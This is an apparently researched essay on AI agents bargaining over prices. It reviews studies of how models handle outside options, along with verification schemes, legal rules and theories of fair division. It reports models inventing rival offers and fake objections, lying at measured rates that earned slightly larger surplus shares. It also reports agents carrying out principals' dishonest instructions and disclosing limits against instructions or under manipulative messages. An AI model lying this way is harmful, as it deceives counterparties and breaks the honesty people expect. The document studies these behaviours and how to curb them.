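|---|---|---|
| Inventing an outside option | The seller's agent has an offer of 60 and claims one of 90 | Compare the agent's claims with its private instructions |
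| Revealing one's own limit | The seller's agent mentions that it would take 60 | Look for disclosures, and for offers that approach the limit quickly |
| Not using a good option | The buyer's agent pays the first price it hears | Compare prices under strong and weak options, or count how often the first offer wins |
| Accepting a deal worse than walking away | The seller's agent accepts 55 | Compare each deal with the agent's limit |

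### Inventing an outside option

The most extensive evidence on lying comes from the exercises of Zhu and colleagues, in which neither side can see the other's BATNA. They collected more than 25,000 negotiations between agents and compared the lie rates of 13 models, measured as the number of lies divided by the number of messages. GPT-5, one of the 13, also judged each transcript, with access to both sides' private instructions. It counted a statement as a lie if the agent misstated its own BATNA or budget, misstated the rules of the exercise, or invented a fact, such as a refusal from its boss. Vague remarks such as "budget is tight" didn't count.

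Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced about 40 lies per 100 messages, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 34 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 32. The rates for xAI's models were much lower, at 16 for Grok 3 and 11 for Grok 4. These figures count every kind of lie, including invented objections from a legal department as well as invented rival bids, so they are only an upper limit on lies about outside options.

The models often lied more when the two sides discussed only price, as in the sale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 50 lies per 100 messages in the price-only exercise and 23 in exercises with several issues. OpenAI's o4-mini told 47 and 6. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiators who can discuss only price have little to argue with except claims nobody can check, such as costs, urgency and quotes from elsewhere. If so, outside options probably account for a good part of the lies in price-only talks.

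Two people independently counted the lies in 96 of the transcripts to test GPT-5, the judge. GPT-5's counts had a correlation of 0.755 with the average of theirs, compared with 0.64 between the two people's own counts. Seven other models did worse as judges, and three of them, including Claude Opus 4.5, agreed only weakly with the people. Zhu and colleagues chose GPT-5 because it did best on these same 96 transcripts, so the 0.755 is probably a little too high. OpenAI's judges also found about 6 more lies per 100 messages from OpenAI's own models than other judges did. Such errors could explain the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not the larger one between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.

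Agents that lied more got a slightly larger share of the surplus. In completed deals over several issues, an agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent got 3.2 percentage points more. A gap of one standard deviation, 0.6 lies per message, corresponds to 1.9 points, or about 0.7 out of the surplus of 40 in the sale. This estimate excludes failed talks, so it doesn't count deals that a lie prevented. Agents that a second judge rated as worse partners for repeat business also got larger shares, by a similar amount. Legality aside, bluffing may therefore suit someone selling one bike better than a supplier who will meet the same buyer next month.

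Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) counted how often AI models invented outside options in *LLM Rationalis?*. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated the sale of a house 100 times, with the same model on both sides. The asking price was $240,000, the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. o4-mini invented an outside option 7 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for people in an earlier experiment with the same house. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The models invented outside options more often when their prompts left out the details of the house and the prices of similar ones nearby, perhaps because they had fewer facts to use in their arguments.

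### When the principal wants the lie

An agent may also bluff because its principal wants it to. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people instruct machine agents in tasks where cheating paid. People asked for more cheating when they didn't have to tell the machine exactly what to do, for instance when they could set it a general goal. An earlier version, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, adds that this happened both when people chose to delegate and when they had to. People did not always ask for more cheating from machines than from human agents, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Task-specific prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

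These tasks were not negotiations, but bargaining offers the same temptation. A seller who would be embarrassed to write "tell them I have an offer of 90" can write "get as much as you can" and leave the agent to invent the offer. A seller who wants an honest agent should forbid that specific lie, for example by telling the agent never to claim an offer it doesn't have. The mandate in *BazaarBench* (2026), a test of agents in second-hand marketplaces, comes close to this. It requires the agent to maximise its principal's gain, but to treat price limits, deadlines and availability as hard constraints and never to put gain above truthfulness.

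### Revealing a limit

An agent can disclose its private limit. In the house sale of Shah and colleagues, sellers run by three of the four models often disclosed their reservation price early, against their instructions. One of these models, GPT-4.1-mini, had a median price of 225,000 dollars, which was the reservation price, so at least half of its sellers gained nothing. People typically settled at 230,000, the midpoint of the bargaining range. Disclosure doesn't fully explain the low prices. GPT-4.1-nano's sellers also disclosed their limits but had a median of 228,500, while the fourth model, GPT-4o-mini, settled at 225,000 too. Some agents have also disclosed private limits after receiving manipulative messages.

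An agent's offers can reveal its limit even if the agent never states it. Bergemann and colleagues had five models bargain in every pairing over 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds each. They measured each agent's concession rate, the share of the gap between its current offer and its limit that it gives up in a round. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, 0.67, and OpenAI's o3 the lowest, 0.47.

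Suppose the buyer in the sale, whose limit is 100, opens at 50. At a rate of 0.67, its next two bids are 83.5 and about 95. At 0.47, they are 73.5 and about 86. A seller who notices that the faster buyer's second step is about a third of its first can work out that the bids are heading for 100.

Conceding quickly didn't bring Gemini 2.5 Flash more deals. As a buyer, it closed 86 per cent of the talks in which a deal was possible and got 24 per cent of the surplus, the lowest figures of any model. o3 closed 98 per cent and got 47 per cent. o3 also did best as a seller. It opened at about three times its limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, and then came down quickly. It took 88 per cent of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68 per cent from a copy of itself. This resembles what economists call screening.

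### Reading the other side

Offers that reveal an agent's limit do harm only if the opponent notices, and models seem poor at noticing. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 price negotiations each against a simulated opponent, whose limit, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) were hidden. The agents reported their estimates of all three as they bargained. Over ten rounds, the overall error of every frontier model stayed level or grew, although each round brought a new offer to learn from. Errors about the opponent's stance contributed the most.

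All 13 models got a smaller share of the surplus, by 1 to 6 percentage points, when the simulated opponent's messages reflected its real stance than when they revealed little about it. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that messages applying pressure led them to bargain erratically.

The researchers also gave the agents exact probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits, calculated by a program from the talks so far. This closed only 1 per cent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's earnings and those of the best strategy the researchers could compute. Telling the model the opponent's true limit, urgency and stance closed the whole gap. The model could exploit a limit it knew for certain but gained almost nothing from knowing which limits were likely. An agent bargaining against such a model therefore loses far more by stating its limit than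 by only hinting at it.

Even so, agents can do well against people. In one exercise by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5 bought a property from students at the end of a business-school negotiation course and got 60 per cent of the surplus in completed deals. In a hiring exercise with several issues, the students got slightly more than half, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Not using a good option

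A better outside option should improve the price, at least when it is worth more than its holder would get anyway. Shah and colleagues tested this by giving one or both sides of the house sale a strong or a weak position. These are the median prices when only the seller's position changed and the prompts included details of the house:

| Model on both sides | Strong seller | Weak seller |
|---|---|---|
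| GPT-4.1-mini | 232,500 | 232,500 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235,000 | 235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225,000 | 225,000 |
| o4-mini | 226,300 | 235,000 |

Three of the models reached the same median price in both cases, and with o4-mini the weak sellers got 8,700 dollars more than the strong ones. Anbarci and Feltovich found that people do respond to their fallbacks, though less than Nash's solution predicts. Shah and colleagues changed the time pressure along with the BATNA, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the BATNA. OpenAI has since replaced all four models. Zhang and colleagues tested much stronger models, but they set the payoff from walking away to zero for both sides, so their tests can't show whether the weakness persists.

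An agent can also miss an outside option by not looking for one. If a buyer has quotes from two shops, each quote is the buyer's outside option in talks with the other shop. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for one of the proposals they receive. The team recorded whether each agent chose the first, second or third proposal to arrive.

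Every model favoured the first proposal, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it. Answering first gave a business an estimated 10-fold to 30-fold advantage. If one shop offers the buyer the item for 95 and another would have offered it for 85 a minute later, an agent that pays at once costs the buyer 10. If many agents behave this way, shops gain more by answering faster than by charging less.

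Customers gained less when their agents had more businesses to choose from. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but models that contacted more businesses did not do better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that an agent that writes to many unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor proposal first and accept it.

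The order of the options matters less when an agent can see them all at once. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between two hotels and presented each choice twice, with the order swapped. Five small models picked the first hotel 88 to 100 per cent of the time, while the other 23 responded mainly to the hotels themselves. They disagreed about which hotel was better, though. On the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of 247 dollars a night and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at 393, so an agent that compares offers may still not choose as its principal would. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, found a strong bias towards options that come first. Neither study repeats the Microsoft test, in which an agent must also decide whether to wait for another offer.

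Training can teach an agent to compare its options before it commits. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent faces three buyers who all open with bids of 9 to 10.50 dollars for an item listed at 34.99, regardless of what they are willing to pay. In the paper's example, the untrained agent settled on one buyer because of these early bids. After training with rewards that a program could check, the agent asked all three for the list price and used their answers to judge who would pay the most. Agents can also be instructed to compare options, as in *BazaarBench*, where the mandate requires them to compare competing offers before accepting one.

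### Accepting a deal worse than walking away

The clearest test of whether an agent will accept a deal worse than its outside option is a negotiation in which no deal can benefit both sides, so every agreement is a mistake by at least one of them. Zhu and colleagues used such a test to select models for their exercises. They had 232 models each negotiate the purchase of a site six times against a copy of themselves, where any deal would have broken a hard limit on one side. Of these, 149 walked away every time and 83 did not. In the main exercises, 95 per cent of the deals that Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 made were at least as good as its outside option, and the other 12 models scored between 97.5 and 100 per cent. The screening had already removed the models most likely to fail, so these figures are weak evidence about the cheaper models that a firm might choose.

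How often an agent breaks its limit also depends on its opponent. In the tests by Bergemann and colleagues, no price satisfied both sides' limits for 200 of the 600 items. Averaged over all opponents, buyers paid more than their limit in at most 0.4 per cent of these negotiations, and sellers went below theirs in 0 to 2.3 per cent. Against o3 as the buyer, however, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit 11.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5 per cent, even though the prompts required every agent to calculate its payoff before it decided. When o3 bargained with itself, neither side broke its limit.

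The models in the study by Zhang and colleagues were mostly newer and did better, though only against a simulated opponent. Twelve of the 13 made no deals in 600 negotiations where no deal could have suited both sides, and the other, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, made one. Some agents made offers beyond their own limit or broke another important rule, but in at most 2 per cent of negotiations. GPT-4o-mini had a perfect record on both measures but still missed nearly half of the deals that would have benefited it.

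Checking a price against a limit is simple, but when a deal has several terms, the agent must first work out what the deal is worth. In exercises with several terms, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 calculated its own payoff correctly in only 5 per cent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12 per cent, while GPT-5.2 was always right. Similar errors caused most of the loss-making contracts that Liang and Xu recorded. Such contracts made up 19.2 per cent of deals among the weakest models.

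Training an agent to get better deals doesn't necessarily teach it when to walk away. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 in two stages. In the first, the models imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led them to close fewer deals. In the second, they practiced against GPT-4.1 and were rewarded for good results, which recovered the lost deals but reduced their share. Bergemann and colleagues blame the rewards, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance. In the sale, the seller's agent should score 0 for refusing 55 and lose 5 for accepting it. The researchers recommend an explicit penalty for deals worse than the agent's limit, and training a model to respect its limit before rewarding it for a larger share.

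## Ways to check or neutralise claims about outside options

When the seller's agent writes "I have another offer at 90", the buyer's agent can ask to see it. A message from the rival bidder that the marketplace confirms as genuine would show that the bidder made the offer. Such evidence also affects sellers who show nothing.

### Showing the offer

Suppose sellers know the buyer's limit of 100, each holds a written offer somewhere between 30 and 90, and the price lies halfway between 100 and the buyer's best estimate of the seller's offer. If no seller showed an offer, the buyer would estimate 60 and pay 80. Every seller with an offer above 60 would then do better to show it. The remaining offers would lie between 30 and 60, so the buyer would estimate 45 for a silent seller and pay 72.5. Sellers with offers above 45 would then show theirs too, and so on, until only a seller with an offer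 of 30 had nothing to gain by showing it. Economists call this unravelling, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described in 1981. As *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises, their result requires evidence that costs nothing to show and a party whom everyone knows to have it.

If showing an offer leaves the seller 5 worse off, perhaps because the rival bidder resents it, sellers with offers below 50 don't show them. The buyer estimates their offers at 40 and pays them 70. A seller with an offer of 50 also ends up with 70 after showing it, because the buyer pays 75 and the seller loses 5.

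Some sellers have good offers they can't prove, such as a neighbour's spoken promise. Suppose half of all sellers have nothing in writing, but their offers are as good on average as the written ones. A seller with a poor written offer can pretend to be one of them, because sellers can't prove that they have nothing in writing. In equilibrium, sellers with written offers below about 55 stay silent, and the buyer pays every silent seller about 77. A seller with a written offer of 40 gains 7 by hiding it. A seller with a spoken offer of 80 refuses the 77, so the buyer and seller miss a deal worth 20 to them in total.

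*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats costly evidence and missing evidence as one problem. Each party has a private cost of showing its evidence, and that cost is infinite for a party with nothing to show. Full disclosure can survive a cost if very bad values are common enough, because others then take silence as a sign of a very bad value. This contradicts the common belief that any cost stops unravelling. The paper tests the model on company managers' earnings forecasts. A fixed cost of disclosure would lead managers to publish only good news, but they published a substantial amount of bad news, which fits costs that vary from firm to firm.

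A genuine document may also be out of date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* considers observations that are exact but whose age only the holder knows. When certification costs anything, holders of fresh observations certify them and holders of stale ones stay silent. A buyer should therefore be wary of an undated screenshot of a rival offer, because the offer may have lapsed.

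Staged offers are harder to deal with because they pass every test of who sent them and when. The seller can ask a friend to write an offer of 90, and if the buyer believes it, the price rises from 80 to 95. Requiring the friend to deposit the 90 doesn't solve the problem, because the friend can buy the item and the seller can return the money privately. The seller loses only if the buyer walks away. Platforms can make the scheme riskier by showing whether the seller's and friend's accounts have traded before.

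A party can sometimes do better by proving that it has an outside option without revealing the option's value. De Magistris points out in *Investing in Outside Options in Bargaining* that a seller who knows the size of a buyer's other quote can undercut it slightly, while a seller who knows only that a quote exists may offer a larger discount than necessary. A buyer with a quote of 98 may therefore want to show the message with the price blacked out. But a wary seller will take the hidden price as a sign of a weak quote, by the logic of unravelling.

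### When the other side can see an offer arrive

Outside options often arrive during negotiations. Hwang and Li (2017), in *Transparency of outside options in bargaining*, studied a seller who offers a series of prices to a buyer who may receive an outside option at a random time. If the seller can see the option arrive, the buyer takes it at once, so the seller knows that a buyer who is still negotiating has no outside option. Frequent offers then bring the price down almost immediately, as the Coase conjecture predicts.

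If only the buyer sees the outside option arrive, there can be other equilibria in which the price doesn't collapse. But Hwang and Li (2013), in *Coasian Bargaining with An Arriving Outside Option*, found that the price can still fall quickly if the hidden option is unlikely enough to arrive.

Buyers would like to promise in advance to reveal every offer they receive, but once an offer arrives, they would rather keep it secret. Sellers benefit when the buyer's offers stay private. An AI agent could make the buyer's promise credible if the buyer set it to forward each new quote automatically, the seller could verify the setting, and the buyer could not switch it off after the first quote.

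A bargainer can also pay to learn about the other side's outside option. *On the Value of Transparency and Information Acquisition in Bargaining* (Gehrig, Levínský and Güth, 2019) presents a model in which the proposer can buy information about the responder's outside option. Proposers bought too much of it under every arrangement, but responders accepted more offers when they could see whether the proposer had bought it.

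### Comparing limits in secret

If a party proves its limit, the other side can make an offer only slightly better than that limit. Some designs avoid this by letting the two agents compare secrets in a place neither principal can see. One such place is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running there.

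Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, apply this to inventions. An inventor has to reveal an idea to sell it, but an investor who has seen the idea no longer needs to pay. In their scheme, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent inside the sealed environment, and the two agree on a price using Nash's solution. If either declines, the program deletes everything. For example, if the invention is worth 100 with the investor's money and 40 to the inventor alone, the price is 70. Stephenson and colleagues prove that both sides do better than without the scheme, as long as the secret isn't valuable enough to make a break-in worthwhile.

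Stephenson and colleagues also allow for agents that misjudge the payment. When the seller should get 60 per cent of the value and the best invention is worth 1, the investor still profits with payment errors of almost 0.4. Capping the agent's budget raises this limit to 0.6. The cap can also act as a tough mandate, since an agent with little money can refuse to pay the Nash price. They suggest that each side could inspect the other's budget beforehand.

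The investor's agent can test the invention, but it can't test whether the inventor would earn 40 alone. The model assumes that both sides know this figure. If the inventor had to report it to the program, claiming 60 would raise their payment from 70 to 80, and the hardware would protect the false figure just as it protects the invention.

An agent also has to know when it is safe to speak openly. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to describe an invention to a buyer's agent and had another model score how much they disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.30 when the prompt said there was no protection and 0.45 when it said there was. It rose only to 0.47 when a tool confirmed the protection, and fell to 0.09 when a tool reported a failed check. All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but their reactions to a successful one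 varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by more than half a point. The protection was fictional, so the scores measure only how the models treated the evidence. An unproven claim of protection in the prompt had a larger average effect than a successful check, so a model can be both too trusting and too cautious.

Cryptography can serve a similar purpose without special hardware. In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026), the two agents encrypt their limits and jointly compute whether the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. They learn only the answer, and the talks end if it is no. Each later offer comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the other side that the offer is within the sender's own limits without revealing anything else about them. When the two offers are close enough, the price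 is their midpoint.

Even a protocol that gives only yes-or-no answers can reveal a party's limit if the other party can run it repeatedly. If a buyer's agent enters 80 and gets a yes, then enters 55 and gets a no, it knows that the seller's limit is between 55 and 80. Starting from a range of 30 to 130, seven answers are enough to find the limit to within a dollar. Such a protocol therefore has to restrict how often the same parties can run it, as Cognizant's arbiter would.

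Hiding the exact limits can also lead to fairer deals. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had ten recent models each bargain against a copy of itself over a single price. They told some pairs only that a deal was possible, which is what the encrypted comparison would reveal, and others both exact limits. They scored each result from 0 to 1 with Nash's product. In the sale, a price of 80 would score 1, 90 would score 0.75, and no deal would score 0. The table gives three of the results for agents that could exchange up to six messages.

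| Model | Told only that a deal is possible | Told both limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Seven of the ten models did better when they knew the limits. Grok 4.7 also increased its deal rate from 80 to 100 per cent, but whichever side opened took most of the surplus. Its sellers got 98.7 per cent of the surplus when they opened and 17.4 per cent when the buyer did. In the sale, those shares mean prices of about 99.50 and 67.

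Erdogan and colleagues paired different models and found that knowing the exact limits helped every pair when the surplus was small, probably because a workable price is then hard to guess. With a large surplus, the three pairs that included GPT-5.1 scored 13 to 28 points lower out of 100 when they knew the limits. Knowing them did more harm in auctions with three buyers and three sellers, where sellers asked for more, most models' buyers offered less, and Claude Opus 5.5 captured 64 per cent of the possible gains instead of 95.

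### Why secrecy does not make the inputs true

A zero-knowledge proof ties a statement to the number its maker committed to, but it doesn't tie that number to the record it supposedly came from. A seller who would accept 60 can therefore encrypt 80, and the proof will confirm that every offer respects a limit of 80. Gopalakrishna (2026) calls this the source-integrity gap in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*.

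Gopalakrishna built a system in which one agent proves that a client's order is below a limit without revealing its size. The proof takes about 6 milliseconds to make and 1 to check, which is fast enough for negotiations. The proof and an attestation refer to each other, so a valid pair shows which program read the number. Someone could still feed that program a false number, so Gopalakrishna proposes that the sealed program open its own encrypted connection to the original record. He has tested the design only with simulated attestations, not real hardware.

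With such a connection, the seller's agent could prove that its marketplace account holds an offer of at least 60, dated today, without revealing the bidder's name or the exact amount. This would stop the agent from inventing an offer, but a friend of the seller could still make a sham one. It would also do little to verify facts that have no outside record, such as how much the buyer would enjoy the item.

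When there is no record to check a claim against, only the bargaining rule can encourage honest answers. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) combines such a rule with encryption for talks between a hacker and a victim. Each side reports a private limit, and a cryptographic technique called garbled circuits computes the ransom without revealing either report. The rule is meant to make honest reporting the best choice for both sides. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem still applies when reports are encrypted, so if the ranges of the two sides' possible limits overlap, such a rule must let some worthwhile deals fail.

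Sealed hardware can also make an agent forget. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, argue that a bargainer that provably forgets earlier offers can't build the reputation for stubbornness that delays agreement in some models. They add that attackers have extracted secrets from this kind of hardware by measuring its timing and memory use. Forgetting doesn't fix the rules that deliberately lose deals when both sides have strong fallbacks, because announcing "no deal" would reveal those fallbacks even if the program erased both reports.

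### Rules that ignore claims

With a posted price, nobody has a reason to bluff. If the marketplace fixes the price at 80 and each side can only accept or refuse, a seller gains nothing by falsely claiming an offer of 90. But a fixed price also blocks some deals that would have worked at another price. If the seller has a real offer of 85 and the buyer would pay up to 100, they lose a deal worth 15. When each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 130, a fixed price of 80 achieves 75 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 84 per cent under the best possible rule.

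The price also can't reward anyone for having a better outside option. But under van Damme and Lang's theorem, an efficient rule generally can't either when the outside options are private and both sides are sure to gain from a deal.

A seller with a real rival bidder can also invite the rival to bid against the buyer. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best to bid its true limit. If the rival would pay up to 75 and the buyer up to 100, the buyer wins and pays 75. The seller doesn't have to prove anything about the rival, but gives up the chance to bargain for part of the remaining 25. The seller could still plant a fake bid of 95, which would raise the buyer's price to 95.

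Models don't always bid truthfully, even when they should. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran an auction where truthful bidding was the right choice, 30 times with each of two models. One always bid its exact value. The other did so in 3.3 per cent of trials, although its bids were close and the right bidder still won every time. They also built a program that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before it reaches the other agent, which made results more consistent for both models. The program can catch an offer that breaks the rules, but it can miss a false claim about a rival bidder, because such a claim can follow every rule.

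### Signed mandates

A digital signature can show what a principal has authorised an agent to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed mandates for purchases. One kind of mandate records what the user wants the agent to buy and under what conditions, and another records the exact basket and price the user approved. Shops and payment companies can check the signatures before a payment goes through.

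Anthropic has considered a similar idea for negotiation, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026). The company has consulted law firms about how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome, and it declined to comment on the report. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* describes the idea as a signed document that verifies the user's instructions and objectives and the rules the agent must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* likens it to a power of attorney. Anthropic is also weighing how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

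A mandate signed by the seller could let the buyer's agent verify a claim by the seller's agent such as "I'm not authorised to go below 95". But the signature proves only that the seller gave that instruction. The seller may still be willing to accept 60, and can sign a new mandate an hour later. If signed limits were hard to revise, both sides would have a reason to set tough ones.

It therefore makes more sense to show the other side the agent's powers than its price limit. The visible part of the agent's instructions could say whether it may close a deal, when it must ask its principal, and that it may never claim an offer it doesn't have. The principal could keep the price limit in a private part, and the agent could attach a zero-knowledge proof that its offer is within the limit, without revealing the limit. Gopalakrishna notes that current agent protocols have no place for such a proof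 because they establish who is speaking, not whether the data is true.

The signature also can't show that the agent understands its principal. The agents in Project Swap often misjudged their owners' taste in books. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams, and suggest that agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they understand their client.

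### What the law allows

American lawyers' ethics rules distinguish bluffing about a limit from inventing a fact. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. Under the rule's second comment, estimates of value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. In an example from the association's Formal Opinion 06-439 (2006), a lawyer whose client's board has authorised a higher figure may still say that the client doesn't wish to settle for more than 50 dollars, but may not say that the board has formally rejected anything higher.

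The rule binds only lawyers, but anyone who invents a rival offer can face a claim for deceit. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a landlord told a tenant that someone else had offered a much higher rent. The tenant agreed to pay that rent and later said that the offer had never existed. The highest court in Massachusetts held that a tenant could sue over such a lie. By the same reasoning, a seller's agent can probably say "I won't go below 80" even if the seller would take 60, but it can't falsely say "I have an offer of 90." Many of the lies that Zhu and colleagues counted, including invented refusals from a boss, are of the forbidden kind.

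The principal may never have asked the agent to lie. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* lists the firm that deploys the agent, the AI provider and the person who wrote its instructions as possibly responsible when an agent exceeds its mandate or makes up a detail. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* compares the signed mandate with the French law of agency, which has barred representatives from going beyond their mandate since 1804. That law assumes that the representative is a person, which an AI agent isn't.

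Recent rules mostly place responsibility on the people and firms that use an AI system. The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template for national laws, attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously.

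These rules don't settle what a claimant has to prove. Deceit normally requires that somebody knew the statement was false, and a seller who wrote only "get as much as you can" may not have known that it was. The buyer could instead argue that the seller was careless to use an agent without forbidding such lies. The transcript would show exactly what the agent claimed, which is better evidence than most spoken haggling leaves. But the buyer would first have to discover that the 90-dollar offer never existed, and the lie in the sale costs the buyer only 15 dollars, far less than a lawsuit.

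## Whether the resulting split is fair

Suppose a court finds that the seller invented the offer of 90 and orders the seller to repay 15. The buyer has then paid 80, the price that the true fallbacks imply. This corrects the false input but doesn't show that 80 is fair. When agents are honest and offers are verified, a procedure can produce exactly the split that Nash's solution gives for the true disagreement point. Calling that split fair also requires explaining why a better fallback should entitle its holder to more.

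### Nash's solution as an arbitrator's ruling

An arbitrator might choose Nash's solution because it is impartial and wastes no possible gain. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, traces this use to 1953, when Howard Raiffa compared Nash's conditions with several alternatives as candidates for a fair arbitration scheme. Binmore rejects this use because he thinks an ethical decision has to compare one person's gains with another's, and Nash's conditions rule out such comparisons. He uses the solution only to predict what self-interested bargainers would agree on, and considers it irrelevant whether anyone likes the result.

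In the earlier division of 100 dollars, 33.3 dollars may be a good prediction of what the cautious person will get. But an arbitrator who awarded that sum would need to explain why someone should get 16.7 dollars less than half because they fear ending up with nothing.

The best defense of arbitration is the practical one that both sides have to agree to it. A risk-neutral person who expects 66.7 from bargaining has no reason to submit to an arbitrator who awards 50. So when arbitration is voluntary, awards have to stay fairly close to what bargaining would produce, whatever the arbitrator thinks of the result.

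### The trumpeter and the pianist

Braithwaite (1955) tried to derive a fair division from game theory in a lecture called *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. Two bachelors, Luke and Matthew, live in adjoining flats. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each spoils the other's playing. Matthew would rather both played at once than neither, and Luke has the opposite preference. Braithwaite used the geometry of the problem to derive a common unit for the two men's utilities, and concluded that Matthew should play on 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

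A simpler calculation with Nash's solution shows where Matthew's extra evenings come from. Score an evening of playing alone as 1 for each man and an evening of listening to the other as 0. Without an agreement, both play every evening, and suppose the din is worth 0.2 to Matthew and 0 to Luke. If Matthew plays alone on a fraction *x* of the evenings, the product of the gains is

(*x* − 0.2)(1 − *x*)

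which is largest at *x* = 0.6. Out of 43 evenings, Matthew gets about 26. He gets more than half because he minds the din less.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, varies Braithwaite's example by making Matthew a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke a violinist who plays sonatas. In the simple calculation, the din of both playing is now worth 1 to Matthew, as much as playing alone, so he accepts nothing less than playing every evening. Rawls points out that, by Braithwaite's analysis, it would be fair for the drummer to play whenever he likes. "Clearly something has gone wrong," he writes, and he argues that the analysis lacks a starting point that is acceptable from a moral point of view. He adds that the economist Amartya Sen made a similar objection to Nash's solution.

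Rawls concludes that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice, because people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling claims by force and cunning, as trial by combat does. In his own theory, people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their talents, wealth or place in society. Nobody can hold out for better terms, because nobody knows which terms would be better for them.

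In his later *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls requires a fair agreement to remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time, since they should not affect the principles that regulate its basic structure (passage reproduced in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). He meant this for a society's main institutions, so it doesn't follow that the price of a used bike should be set without regard to other bids.

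The seller's outside offer of 60 comes from someone who wants the item, so if the buyer would pay only 50, the item should probably go to the other bidder, whereas the drummer's indifference to noise is no reason for him to have the evenings. But a seller's fallback can also be low because the seller is under pressure. If the seller must move out on Friday and can get only 20 elsewhere, Nash's solution lowers the price to 60, although the item and its value to the buyer haven't changed.

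### A starting point free of harm

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) keeps bargaining as the source of moral principles but restricts what people may bring to it. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, describes this restriction as a "proviso", adapted from John Locke's condition on acquiring property, that nobody may improve their own position through interaction that worsens someone else's. You worsen someone's position if you leave them worse off than they could expect to be in your absence, and failing to help them doesn't count.

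Without the seller, the buyer could get the item from a shop for 100. A seller who persuades the shop to stop supplying the buyer, raising the buyer's next best price to 120, violates the proviso. A buyer who prepares a damaging review also violates it. A seller who finds a better bidder does not violate it, even though the buyer ends up paying more, because the buyer can still get the item elsewhere for 100.

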